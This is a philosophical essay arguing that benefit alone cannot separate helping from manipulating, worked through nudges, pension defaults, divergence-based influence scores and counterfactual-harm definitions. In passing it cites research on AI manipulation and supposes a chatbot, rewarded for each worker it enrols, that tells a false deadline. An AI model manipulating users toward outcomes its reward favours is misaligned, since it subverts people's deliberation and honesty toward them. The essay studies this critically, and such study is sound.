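# Beneficial manipulation and nudging: why benefit alone cannot separate helping from manipulating

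## What do nudging, manipulation and a benefit test mean?

Beneficial manipulation is influence that is manipulative in its method and leaves its target better off. Debate about it centres on nudges, which are small changes to how a choice is presented that push people towards one option and leave the others open. In a standard case, a surgeon thinks an operation is the best course for a patient, and knows that patients consent more often when they hear that 90% of people survive it than when they hear that 10% die. So the surgeon says "90% survive". The figure is accurate, the patient can still refuse, and the operation will probably do the patient good. People disagree about whether the surgeon has helped the patient decide or manipulated them. One way to try to settle this is to look at whether the patient ends up better off.

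The surgeon is relying on a real effect. In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982), McNeil and colleagues asked 238 patients, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation therapy. All three groups found surgery more attractive when the figures gave the probability of living rather than dying. *Numbers do not add up!* (Macchi and Zulato, 2021) reports that 75% of these respondents chose surgery under the survival wording and 58% under the mortality wording. When Macchi and Zulato repeated the experiment with 150 students in Milan, the gap was much wider, at 81.3% against 20.0%. Students of medicine and statistics were no less susceptible than anyone else.

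It is less clear why this happens. The usual explanation is that the two wordings carry the same information and people react to the emphasis. Macchi and Zulato attribute the effect to arithmetic instead. The mortality version listed running totals (10 dead during surgery, 32 by one year, 66 by five), and some students added them up and got 108 deaths among 100 patients. When the researchers gave figures that readers could safely add, the effect disappeared. Yeo's *Framing effects from misleading implicatures* draws on different experiments, by the psychologist David Mandel, in which 64% of subjects took a bare number of deaths to mean "at least" that many. A patient who reads numbers this way takes "90 survive" as a minimum and is too optimistic, so the surgeon's wording misleads even though it is true. Other researchers have failed to reproduce part of Mandel's result. Yeo's remedy is simple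 in any case, since the surgeon can say "exactly 90" or give both numbers.

### Nudges and choice architecture

The vocabulary for such cases comes mostly from the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein (2008) use the term "choice architect" for anyone who organises the context of other people's decisions, including doctors who explain treatments. Choice architecture is the layout of a person's options: their order, their framing, and the default, which is the option that takes effect if the person does nothing. A nudge is any feature of that layout that predictably changes behaviour "without forbidding any options or significantly changing their economic incentives". Placing fruit at eye level is a nudge, but banning junk food is not, because a ban forbids an option. Thaler and Sunstein also count accidental features as nudges, but the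 ethical debate concerns deliberate ones, since nobody regards an accident as manipulation.

Many nudges work because people are biased. In this literature, a bias is a systematic, predictable departure from sound reasoning or choice. Examples include sensitivity to framing and inertia. To illustrate inertia, Thaler and Sunstein cite a study of a pension plan for college professors in which the median participant made no changes to the allocation of their money over a whole career. At one point they define a nudge more narrowly, as a factor that influences real people but that a perfectly rational agent would ignore, which makes human fallibility part of the idea. Yet Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, also counts reminders and plain information as nudges. One of his examples is a doctor who texts a forgetful heart patient about his pills, which does not seem manipulative.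 Calling something a nudge therefore does not settle whether it manipulates anyone.

Thaler and Sunstein call their programme libertarian paternalism. It is paternalist because institutions may steer people towards better choices, and libertarian because people stay free to choose otherwise. They introduce it in *Nudge* with an imaginary director of school catering, Carolyn, who finds that she can raise or cut the consumption of many foods by as much as a quarter by moving them around. Friends suggest that she could arrange the food to leave the pupils best off, arrange it at random, try to match what pupils would pick on their own, favour the suppliers who pay the largest bribes, or maximise profit. Thaler and Sunstein prefer the first option. Moving the carrots to eye level is the same act whether Carolyn does it for the children's health or for a carrot grower's bribe, and it draws the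 children's eyes in the same way. The example therefore suggests that steering is acceptable because of the good it does.

### Where manipulation fits

Manipulation is usually described as influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion, and that people tend to think objectionable. Rational persuasion works by giving a person reasons to assess, while coercion works by force or by threats that leave no acceptable alternative, such as a thief's "your money or your life". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of Irving, who has run out of arguments but still wants Tonya to do something. He might exaggerate the advantages, make her feel guilty, nag, threaten to sulk, or get her to doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his.

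Defining manipulation as any influence other than argument or threat would include harmless behavior. Somebody who dresses up for a job interview influences the interviewer this way, but it would be odd to call that manipulation. Philosophers have tried defining manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, as pressure, and as combinations of these, but no definition has won general agreement. Sunstein, in *Manipulation*, doubts that a single definition will cover every case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

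The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates two questions that arguments about nudges tend to confuse. The identification question is which forms of influence are manipulative, and the evaluation question is when manipulation is wrong and why. Answering one need not settle the other. Sunstein thinks that a doctor might manipulate a patient to reduce a serious health risk, and that doing so might be good. On his view it would still be manipulation. It might also still be pro tanto wrong, meaning there is a real reason against it, even if other reasons outweigh that one. Many philosophers look for that reason in autonomy, a person's capacity to govern their own choices by their own values and reasoning.

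Some recent work on AI chatbots also separates whether an exchange is manipulative from whether the manipulation is wrong. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) presents a taxonomy of emotional manipulation that addresses these questions in two stages. The first depends largely on whether the system hides its goal, and benefit to the user is considered only in the second. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) treats manipulation as a harmful subset of persuasion, but it also identifies manipulation by its process, the deliberate subversion of a person's reasoning.

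### Three versions of the benefit test

A benefit test is any rule that classes influence as help if it leaves the influenced person better off, and as manipulation only if it leaves them worse off. Such a rule answers the identification question and the evaluation question at one go. Philosophers seldom defend it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds few, if any, defences even of the milder claim that manipulation is wrong only when and because it harms its target. Outside philosophy the idea has more of a following, partly because it comes in several versions and it is easy to slide from one to another:

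1. The person ends up better off. The comparison is with how things would have gone without the influence. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, cite a definition of harm with this structure: an action harms someone if and only if they would have been better off, on balance, had nobody performed it.
2. The influencer means the person to end up better off. Here the aim counts and the result does not.
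3. The person would judge themselves better off. This is the own-judgement test, and it comes from Thaler and Sunstein, who want choice architects to improve people's lives "as judged by themselves".

Suppose the surgeon's patient consents and dies during the operation, but would have lived for years without it. The surgeon fails the first version of the test and passes the second. A defender of the first version can reasonably reply that the test should use expected benefit, the balance of likely gains and losses on the evidence available when the surgeon spoke. This brings the first version close to the second, but the two still differ, because an incompetent surgeon may mean well and still offer an operation that any competent colleague would expect to do harm.

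Sunstein's guiding standard is welfare, and he treats people's own judgements as a good but imperfect way of finding out whether a nudge has increased it. He admits that the own-judgement test leaves open whether to use the judgements people make before the nudge or after it, and whether to use their actual judgements or those they would make with full information and no biases. Often these choices make no difference. In one of his examples, a professor named Edna has long wanted to join her university's pension plan but has never got around to it. The university starts enrolling staff automatically, and she is glad of this both before and after. The choice of judgement matters more in the case of Thomas, who has a serious illness and cannot decide whether to have an operation. If his doctor advises him to have it, stressing how much he stands to lose otherwise, he agrees. If the doctor instead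 advises against it, with the same stress on what he stands to lose, he agrees to that. Sunstein supposes that Thomas will think himself better off either way. He concludes that in such cases the test narrows the range of acceptable nudges without identifying the best one, and that choosing between them requires some direct inquiry into Thomas's welfare.

### Why the test appeals

Benefit looks measurable, since hospitals count survivors and pension funds count savings, whereas no instrument measures whether a sentence engaged a patient's reason. The benefit test also gives the expected results in familiar cases. A marketer who knowingly sells a useless baldness cure fails, because the customer pays and gets nothing in return. A teacher passes, despite perhaps changing a student's beliefs and desires far more than any marketer could. A doctor who talks a reluctant patient into taking a drug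 the patient needs also passes. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, defends the surgeon using the classical utilitarianism of Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill. On this view, if the doctor is convinced that the patient would benefit, the persuasive wording is ethical, and choosing a less persuasive one is arguably malpractice.

Public opinion seems to lean the same way. According to The Conversation's *Do people like government nudges*, survey respondents in many nations accept nudges that promote people's health, safety or welfare and reject nudges with illegitimate goals. These surveys measure approval, though, and a person can approve of a nudge while thinking it manipulative. The same respondents disliked a default that would give their money to a good charity unless they objected, apparently because they wanted any such gift to be a conscious choice, so at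 least some of them cared how the decision was made.

Thaler, the best-known advocate of nudging, also applies a benefit test. He signs copies of *Nudge* with the words "Nudge for good", and in a newspaper column that The Living Library reposted, he asks for good reason to believe that a nudge will improve the welfare of the people it targets. But his other two principles concern method: nudges should be transparent and never misleading, and opting out should be as easy as possible.

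Another argument for the test starts from the claim in *Nudge* that no design is neutral. A cafeteria has to put something first, and a surgeon has to say something. If some steering is unavoidable, it can seem that all we can judge is where it leads. The surgeon is a poor example, though, because the surgeon could say "90 survive and 10 die", and Yeo cites evidence that the order of the two numbers does not sway people the way either number alone does.

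### The size of an influence and its moral sign

The benefit test is especially attractive to anyone trying to measure influence mathematically. A divergence measure gives a number for how far one agent's influence shifts the probabilities of another's choices. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) used one in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* to train software agents in simple games, where they rewarded an agent for affecting what the other agents did. To score a move, they compared the probabilities of a second agent's next action given the move the influencing agent had actually made with a weighted average of those probabilities over all the moves it might have made. If the two sets of probabilities match, the move had no influence and the score is zero. The score rises as the difference between them grows. They measured this difference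 with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure from information theory, which *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey of its field, also presents as a suitable measure of causal influence.

The same comparison works for the surgeon. It sets the patient's chance of consenting after hearing "90% survive" against the patient's average chance across the things the surgeon might have said. If that average is 50%, a wording that raises the chance of consent to 80% gets the same score as one that lowers it to 20%. The means don't affect the score either, so a careful explanation of the tumour, a well-chosen frame and a lie all score the same if each raises the chance to 80%.

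Jaques and colleagues knew that their score had this limitation. In one of their games, an influencing agent learned to move only when it was pursuing an apple, so a neighbour could infer from its movement that there was an apple out of sight. Groups that learned under the influence reward also earned more in total. But they acknowledge that one agent may also influence another "in a non-cooperative way". Their solution was to reward influence that passed through messages, which the receiving agent could ignore. They argue that a receiver that learns only from its own rewards will change its behaviour only in response to messages that help it. This argument does not apply well to people, because the framing experiments suggest that a surgeon's choice of words influences many patients even though they are free to ignore it.

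Someone who knows only the size of an influence therefore needs another way to tell whether it was help or manipulation. The obvious criterion is benefit, which counts the shift as help if the patient gains by it and as manipulation if the patient loses. Wellbeing can be measured and recorded alongside the probability of consent. Facts about how the surgeon produced the shift could also have distinguished help from manipulation, but they were lost when the surgeon's words were reduced to a pair of probabilities.

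## Where does a benefit test give the wrong answer?

Suppose an employer offers a good pension plan. Each worker has a 40% chance of joining if the employer does nothing, and a 90% chance if the employer does something to encourage them. Joining gives a worker 1,000 units of welfare, and staying out gives none. The real evidence on pension defaults is messier than these invented numbers, but they are enough to calculate the two quantities that a simple benefit test might use.

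One is D, the divergence between a worker's choice probabilities with and without the influence. Call the chance of joining p₀ without the influence and p₁ with it. For a choice between two options, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is:

D = p₁ ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))

The formula takes each option in turn, finds the logarithm of the ratio between its two probabilities, and weights the result by how likely that option is under the influence. Joining contributes 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.4), or about 0.73. Staying out contributes 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.6), or about −0.18. The total is about 0.55 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms, which is the same as 0.79 bits. (Swapping p₀ and p₁ gives 0.75 nats instead, so anyone comparing two influences has to keep to one order.)

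The other quantity is B, the change in the worker's expected welfare:

B = (p₁ − p₀) × (welfare from joining − welfare from staying out)

If 50 more workers in a firm of 100 join and each gains 1,000, the average gain across all 100 is 0.5 × 1,000, or 500.

D limits how much good or harm an influence could have done, but does not show which it did. By Pinsker's inequality, the change in a probability can be no larger than the square root of D/2. In the pension case that is about 0.52, so an influence of this size could not make a worker better or worse off by more than about 525. *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (2026) similarly uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to cap what an agent can gain by misrepresenting its profile to a regulator. Treating the divergence as a measure of manipulation makes sense in that model because the model already assumes that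 the agent is misrepresenting itself, but the pension figures include no such assumption.

### Four ways to fill a pension plan

Now suppose that four employers get exactly these results by different means:

- One sits down with each worker and explains what the plan costs, what it pays and what the alternatives are.
- One enrols everybody automatically, and relies on inertia to keep them in.
- One tells the workers that the plan closes to new members on Friday, which is false.
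- One tells them that only a selfish parent would expect their children to support them in old age, and keeps this up until they feel guilty enough to sign.

D is 0.55 and B is 500 in all four cases, so a rule that uses only D and B must give all four employers the same verdict. But the explanation is rational persuasion and the false deadline is a very clear case of manipulation, so any shared verdict is wrong about at least one of them.

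The argument needs only one pair of influences that have the same results but differ in whether they are manipulative. People disagree about whether defaults manipulate anyone, but the argument holds without the default or the guilt trip. Measuring results in more detail would not fix the test. A rule that used each worker's bank balance for the next forty years would still fail if an explanation and a lie could lead to the same balances.

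Counting the side effects of a lie or a guilt trip changes the benefit test's verdict only if they cancel the entire gain. A defender of the test might object that these methods would benefit workers less in real life, because some workers will find out about the lie and stop trusting the employer, and a guilt trip is unpleasant. B should include these harms, but if the discomfort of the guilt trip lowers each worker's benefit by 30, B is still 470 and the guilt trip still counts as help. So the better the pension, the more harm an employer can do in getting people to join and still pass the test.

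The defender could also accept the result and say that a lie that leaves people better off is help. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people who debate whether paternalistic nudges are wrongfully manipulative do not treat proof that the nudges benefit their targets as settling the matter. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) similarly holds that a desirable goal does not remove the ethical problem if the process bypasses reasoning or consent. We could use the word "manipulation" only for harmful influence, but we would then need another word for what the employer's false deadline has in common with a swindler's, and we would have to ask the original question about that word.

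Ignoring benefit and testing only for intentional influence is no better. Carroll and colleagues report that, because it is so hard to say which influence is harmful, some researchers have proposed classing all intentional influence as manipulative. Carroll and colleagues object that a program that chooses the order of maths exercises exists to change what students believe, and would be useless if it didn't. People can also consent to influence, for instance by asking a recommendation system to get them to learn more maths.

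### Honest advice that does harm

The benefit test also makes the opposite mistake. Suppose a financial adviser reads the documents for a different pension plan, misreads the fee table, and sincerely recommends that workers join. The adviser explains the reasoning and answers questions, and the chance of joining rises from 40% to 90%. The fees are so high that everyone who joins loses 1,000. D is again 0.55, and B is −500. The benefit test therefore counts this as manipulation. The workers can fairly complain that the adviser was careless, but the adviser believed the advice and gave them reasons to assess.

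Using expected benefit instead of actual benefit would not help, because the correct fees were in the documents all along and a competent reader would have expected a loss. The false deadline shows that benefit is not sufficient to make an influence innocent, and the adviser's case shows that it is not necessary.

The adviser does pass the version of the test that looks at intentions, because the adviser meant well. But so does the employer with the false deadline, if the employer sincerely wants the workers to have a comfortable retirement. This version also classes some people as manipulators when they have manipulated nobody. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk describes a marketer who puts up a poster setting out the real benefits of a new medicine. The marketer can avoid manipulating the people who walk past without caring about all of their ends. Klenk thinks that someone who cares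 only about the outcome seems manipulative, while someone who cares only about the process does not.

The own-judgement test can also give the wrong answer. Workers who are glad to have a pension may judge themselves better off under all four employers. Perhaps some of them would still resent the lie, but a test that counts their resentment partly measures what they think of the method, so it is no longer a test of benefit alone.

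Many philosophers think that manipulation works by putting people into a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, but they disagree about whose standard decides what is faulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes accounts on which the influencer must regard the state as faulty from accounts on which it must really be faulty. The mistaken adviser meets the second, objective standard, because the belief the workers were given is false. But it would be odd to conclude that every honest mistake is manipulation, and an account that uses the objective standard can avoid this by adding a condition about method. Jason Hanna, for example, suggests that manipulation involves the intentional use of nonrational means, and the adviser used none.

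### What definitions of manipulation do with benefit

Most definitions of manipulation that researchers have proposed give benefit only a small part, which one would not expect if benefit settled whether an influence is manipulative. *Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) defines manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. For instance, a belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion falls short if it does not suit the situation. The false deadline fits this definition, and so does the guilt trip if the guilt is excessive, but the explanation does not. Whether the workers gain from joining the plan makes no difference to any of these results.

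Anne Barnhill starts from the same idea and adds a clause about self-interest. In her definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes, the manipulated person falls short of an ideal in a way that is "typically not in her self-interest", or that probably goes against her interests in the case at hand. Klenk takes this to mean that manipulation must hurt the person's interests. If so, the false deadline is not manipulation, because the workers gain from believing it. But the word "typically" seems to allow for exceptions. False beliefs about deadlines are usually bad for people, even if this one helps these workers, and on that reading the lie is manipulation. On either reading, Barnhill's definition is not a benefit test, because it first requires a fault in the person's beliefs, desires or emotions. The clear explanation is therefore not manipulation under her definition, whatever happens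 to the pension fund afterwards.

*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) defines manipulation for AI systems that act by producing text. Such a system's communication is manipulative if a person responds to it in a way that benefits the system, and does so for at least one of three reasons: the system bypassed the person's rational deliberation, the person adopted a faulty mental state, or the person was under pressure because the system would penalise them for not complying. One can often infer what benefits the system from its training objective. Kenton and colleagues deliberately did not require that the person lose anything. They give the example of graphic images of the dangers of smoking, which may bypass deliberation and still do the viewer good, and say that for safety they would rather know about such behaviour. They admit that this makes the definition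 broad, since it could also cover a sad story or a joke that depends on a moment's false belief.

Suppose the employer has a chatbot promote the pension and trains it with a reward for every worker who joins. The false deadline then counts as manipulation under this definition, although the workers gain, and the explanation does not. Kenton and colleagues require a benefit to the system because they want to separate manipulation that training encourages from mere error. That is a reasonable aim, but an honest mistake can also be rewarded. If the chatbot misread the fees, as the human adviser did, and so talked workers into a bad plan, it would earn its reward because of their false belief. Under the definition, this would be manipulation. Kenton and colleagues do not require intent, so they might accept that result for a machine, but it would be harsh on a human adviser who made the same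 mistake and happened to earn a commission.

Carroll and colleagues describe four axes along which notions of manipulation differ, and do not offer a single definition. The axes are incentives (whether influencing people raises the system's reward in training), intent (whether the system behaves as if it were planning to influence them), covertness (how far people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them) and harm. Because harm is a separate axis, an influence can score high on the other three and do no harm. They say that paternalistic nudges "might be considered beneficial manipulations", citing organ-donor forms, where registrations rise when people count as donors unless they opt out. (Their paper has opt-in and opt-out the wrong way round.) But they add that one could call even these nudges harmful, because they override autonomy or rational deliberation. If "harm" can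 include that, it is no longer the opposite of B.

Benefit is much more prominent in *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), which discusses robots that adapt to individual users. It defines manipulation as exploiting people's thoughts or feelings in ways that mainly serve the aims of the system or its designer "rather than the user's reflective interests". By this definition, an employer who lies to workers purely for their sake is not manipulating them. But *Responsible Personalisation* also accepts some influence as ethical, provided that it is transparent, helps users towards their own goals and allows informed refusal. The employer's lie is not transparent, so it is not clearly acceptable even though it does not count as manipulation. The definition is close to a benefit test, but the conditions for acceptable influence also cover the method used, which a benefit test leaves out.

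### Better off than what?

So far "better off" has meant better off than if the employer had done nothing, but other comparisons are possible. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) formally define harm and benefit by comparison with a chosen default action. For every way events might turn out, they compare the person's welfare after the real action with their welfare after the default. The difference counts as harm if the default would have been better and as benefit if it would have been worse. Averaging each over all the possibilities gives the expected harm and the expected benefit. Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm equals the change in expected welfare, which is B.

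This shows that B can conceal harm. Their example is a disease that kills half of the people who get it. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80% and kills the other 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive. But the first treatment kills nobody, while half of the people killed by the second, or 10% of all patients, would have recovered without it. The pension plan could work the same way. Perhaps the false deadline brings in 55 workers in every 100 and drives away 5 who would have joined if nobody had rushed them. B would still be 500, but it would be 550 in benefit minus 50 in harm.

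Separating harm from benefit improves the benefit test but does not fix it. If all four employers bring in the same 50 workers and drive nobody away, each produces an expected benefit of 500 and no harm, so the test gives all four the same result.

The answer a benefit test gives also depends on the default action chosen for comparison. Compared with silence, the false deadline is worth 500 to the average worker. It is worth nothing compared with a clear explanation that would also have persuaded 90% to join, and it leaves the average worker 50 worse off compared with an excellent explanation that would have persuaded 95%. The same lie, told to the same people with the same result, can therefore count as beneficial, neutral or harmful. D also changes with the comparison. If the explanation would have persuaded 90%, D is zero, as if the lie had influenced nobody.

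Richens and colleagues leave the choice of default to whoever is using the definition, and *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) also defines the harm of a decision relative to a chosen baseline. In the examples Richens and colleagues discuss, the natural default often depends on what people owe one another. If a doctor ignores clinical guidelines and leaves a patient untreated, and the patient dies, the natural comparison is with the treatment the doctor should have given. If a passer-by with no duty of care does not treat the patient, the natural comparison is with doing nothing, so the passer-by has failed to help but has done no harm. Something similar must be true of the employer. To decide whether to compare the lie with silence or with an honest explanation, we need to know whether the employer owed the workers an honest explanation. Once we know that, we have most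 of what we need to judge the lie without calculating B.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, compare outcomes with a default level of welfare instead of a default action, and they accept that people will disagree about what that level should be. They imagine a hospital whose AI system reads brain scans more accurately than humans do overall, but misses one patient's operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family compares this with what a human doctor would probably have found. The hospital replies that using the system was the best policy, and that the only fair comparison is with outcomes possible under that policy. Beckers and colleagues see it as a strength that their definition shows exactly what the two sides disagree about. That seems right for a definition of harm, but it is less useful to someone who hoped that measuring benefit would make moral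 argument unnecessary.

Researchers who train software agents have looked for baselines that need less judgement. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) considers three for agents that should not damage their surroundings. Comparing the world with its starting state penalises an agent for changes it did not cause. Carroll and colleagues object in the same way to using a person's starting state, because people change without anyone manipulating them, and many changes, such as becoming better informed, are good. Another baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted, which can also cause problems. *Autonomous Alignment* settles on comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, so doing nothing is never penalised. This may suit a robot in a room full of vases, but it suits an adviser badly. If the employer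 tells the lie on Monday, hears a worker repeat it on Tuesday and says nothing, the silence on Tuesday counts as harmless.

Some researchers have tried to estimate how people's preferences would have shifted without a system that recommends news or videos. Carroll and colleagues, one of whom worked on this approach, ask what "without" should mean. Users might have seen random recommendations, the newest posts first, or a competitor's recommendations, or they might have had no platform at all. Each alternative gives a different baseline, so anyone using this approach has to choose one.

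Comparing an outcome with what would otherwise have happened also gives the wrong answer when someone else was about to commit the same wrong. In a standard puzzle that Richens and colleagues discuss, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Bob is no worse off than if Alice had not stolen them, yet Alice has plainly harmed him. Similarly, if a salesman tells a ruinous lie to a customer whom a rival was about to deceive in the same way, D and B are both zero. Richens and colleagues solve the puzzle by holding Eve's behaviour fixed and asking what Alice's action did directly. This works, but it requires a model of how the action produced its result, which is much more information than D and B provide.

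Even a complete causal model may not settle whether an act harmed someone. Richens and colleagues compare a thief who steals one dollar from Bob, and thereby prevents another thief from stealing two, with a person who shoots Bob to spare him from being tortured to death. The two stories have the same causal structure, but most people would say that the thief harmed Bob, and Richens and colleagues report the view that the shooter did not. They conclude that harm can be direct or overall, and that whether one person harmed another has no single answer until the kind of harm is specified.

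Comparing more than two options can also give inconsistent rankings. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, give an example with three tuberculosis treatments in which the second is less harmful than the first, the third is less harmful than the second, and yet the third is more harmful than the first, so a doctor could not use these comparisons to rank them. Sawant and Stensrud recommend a definition based on expected utility, which always gives a consistent ranking. For a benefit test, though, adopting that definition means returning to something very like B, which treats the four employers alike.

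### Could a better benefit test work?

The most natural way to repair the benefit test is to count lost autonomy as a harm. The workers who believed the false deadline gained a pension but lost some control over their decision, and perhaps that loss should count against the benefit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many ethicists regard manipulation as intrinsically harmful because people being manipulated are not in control of their own behaviour.

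Suppose we subtract 600 whenever an influence takes away a worker's control. The clear explanation still scores 500 and the lie now scores −100, so the test gives the right verdict on both. But to know when to subtract the 600, someone must first look at how each employer got the workers to join and identify which employers interfered with the workers' reasoning. The choice probabilities cannot show which ones did, because the probabilities are the same in all four cases. The test therefore counts manipulation as a harm only after someone has detected it.

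*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind paper, separates process harm from outcome harm. Manipulation always causes process harm because it subverts a person's deliberation, while outcome harm depends on whether the manipulation succeeds and whether the result is bad for the person. In nine studies with 10,101 participants, an AI model tried to change people's minds about public policy, finance and health. The researchers measured process harm by counting manipulative cues in what the model wrote, so they needed a list of what counts as a manipulative cue. As a proxy for outcome harm, they measured how much people's beliefs and behaviour changed. They called this "persuasive efficacy" rather than "manipulative efficacy" because people may change their minds in response to manipulative or non-manipulative cues. The frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently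 predict how successful the model was, so the researchers could not have inferred one measure from the other.

A defender might try to avoid the circle by detecting a loss of autonomy without using the concept of manipulation, for example by checking whether the workers acted on a false belief. But then this check would separate the lie from the explanation, and B would play no part in distinguishing them. Klenk raises a similar worry about rescuing a definition by adding more norms. He imagines a politician who wins votes with good arguments for protecting the environment but doesn't care about it. One could say the politician makes voters break a norm against acting on insincere influence. Klenk replies that this comes close to defining manipulation as getting people to break a norm against being manipulated.

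Even with the penalty of 600 for taking away control, the lie would score 400 and count as help again if the pension were worth 2,000 instead of 1,000, although the employer would be telling the same lie to the same workers. A higher penalty only raises the pension value at which this happens. If the penalty is infinite, no pension can excuse the lie, but then the pension's benefits have no effect on the verdict. And no penalty changes the −500 scored by the honest adviser with the wrong fees, who took nobody's control away.

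Another repair is to judge kinds of influence by their typical results, much as Barnhill's clause does. False deadlines usually cost people money, so a false deadline counts as manipulation even when it gets somebody a good pension. Careful, honest explanations usually help, so an honest explanation doesn't count as manipulation even when it contains a mistake. This repair handles both of the original failures without requiring anyone to know what the worker is thinking.

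A rule based on typical results goes wrong in unusual cases. Suppose that most people who follow their friends' sincere tips about which shares to buy lose money. The rule would then class sincere tips as manipulation. Some manipulative habits may also usually do good. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the philosopher Shlomo Cohen's view that manipulation is not even typically bad, because it includes much of what people do to smooth over awkwardness and calm one another's insecurities. If he is right about the effects of these influences, the rule would have to say that they are not manipulation, even though Cohen counts them as manipulation.

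The rule also depends on how we sort influences into kinds. The employer's lie is a false deadline, and false deadlines usually do harm. But it also fits a narrower description, a false deadline that a well-meaning employer uses to get workers into a good pension plan, and lies of that kind may usually do good. Results alone do not tell us which description to use. If we sort by method and group this lie with the swindler's, we get the verdict we wanted, but only because we have already assumed that method is the similarity that matters.

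## Do nudges that use people's biases manipulate them?

Manipulation is easy to see when it involves a lie, as when an employer invents a deadline, but most nudges contain no lie. A canteen manager who puts the fruit first makes no claim at all, and a government that counts people as organ donors unless they object may have announced the rule publicly. If such nudges manipulate people, it must be because of how they influence the mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no consensus about which psychological mechanisms make a nudge manipulative. Nudges use quite different mechanisms, so it makes sense to consider them separately.

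### What does each kind of nudge do with a bias?

A text message reminding a patient to take a pill depends on forgetfulness, but it also counteracts it, because a patient who has read the message decides with the pill in mind. A default that relies on inertia exploits a bias, even if the person is glad of the result, because it leaves the inertia in place and uses it to lead the person to the option that the designer chose.

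| Kind of nudge | Example | Bias it depends on | What it does with the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying information | Calorie counts beside the dishes | None | Nothing, if the information is fair |
| Reminding | A text about a pill | Forgetfulness | Counteracts it |
| Invoking a social norm | "Most people pay their tax on time" | Conformity, in some people | Exploits it where other people's behaviour is no guide |
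| Ordering items | Fruit at the entrance, cookies at the end | Taking the first thing that will do | Exploits it, if it is a bias |
| Framing | "90% survive" | Sensitivity to wording | Exploits it |
| Setting a default | Donor unless you object | Inertia | Exploits it, except in people with another reason to leave the default alone |

Even accurate information can steer people by what it includes. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that nutrition labels might lead shoppers to choose food for health rather than taste. That seems a weak reason to call a label manipulative, since shoppers already know that foods like cookies taste good.

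Appeals to social norms are harder to classify. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, doubts that publicising how many people pay their taxes is a nudge, because telling people a fact in the hope that they will find it relevant looks like ordinary persuasion. Some energy bills carry a smiling or frowning face, depending on whether the household uses less or more than the local average. The faces show what other people approve of, but they probably also affect the householder's feelings. The neighbours' energy use is decent evidence of what a household could manage with, so a householder who takes it into account is not obviously biased. A householder who only wants to get rid of the frowning face is closer to being biased.

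Parmer's version of the cafeteria is at a technology firm, where a "Wellness Guru" puts well-lit bowls of fruit at the entrance and trays of cookies below waist height at the far end. The employees may be satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough instead of comparing them all. If so, an employee who would enjoy chocolate cake more than an apple takes the apple because it comes first and is good enough. Whether satisficing is a bias or a sensible way to choose lunch matters a good deal.

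A pension default relies on inertia to keep people in a plan that inertia would otherwise have kept them out of. This undoes the damage the bias would have done, so someone might object to the last row of the table and say that the default counteracts the bias. But that would be judging the nudge by its result, which is the benefit test again.

### Does the organ-donation default work, and on whom?

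Under an opt-in rule, people become organ donors after death only if they agreed to it in life, while under an opt-out rule they become donors unless they objected. *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates* (Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2003 study that drew attention to the difference. In seven European countries with an opt-out rule, an average of 98% of people counted as consenting, against about 15% in four countries with an opt-in rule. The 98% includes everyone who did not object, whether or not they had actually agreed.

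People can have good reasons to leave a default alone, although inertia is the usual explanation for the gap between opt-in and opt-out systems. In *Does opt-out legislation crowd out living organ donations?*, Felder and Abbasi (2025) set out a model in which c is the burden of declaring a preference, in time and trouble, and v is the value a person places on being a donor, which is negative for people who would rather not donate. Under opt-in, only people with v above c sign up. Under opt-out, only people with v below −c object. The two rules therefore give different results for everyone in between, whose preference is too weak to justify filling in a form. If c is 5 and v is 3, for example, ignoring the form is rational, and nobody in the model is biased. Inertia is a further factor when people also put off forms that they would gain a lot by filling in.

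Opt-in and opt-out rules both seem to leave some people with a status they do not want. In a representative German survey that Felder and Abbasi cite, 17% of respondents favoured donating but had never formally said so, so Germany's opt-in rule does not count them as donors. Donor Alliance (2025), an American organ-donation organisation, reports a government-commissioned study in which 34% of people said they would opt out if the United States presumed their consent. In Austria, which presumes consent, 99.5% of people are registered donors, according to Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues (2025) in *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults*. Austrians may be keener on donation than Americans, and people do not always do what they say in surveys, but the size of the gap suggests that some people who would object never get round to opting out.

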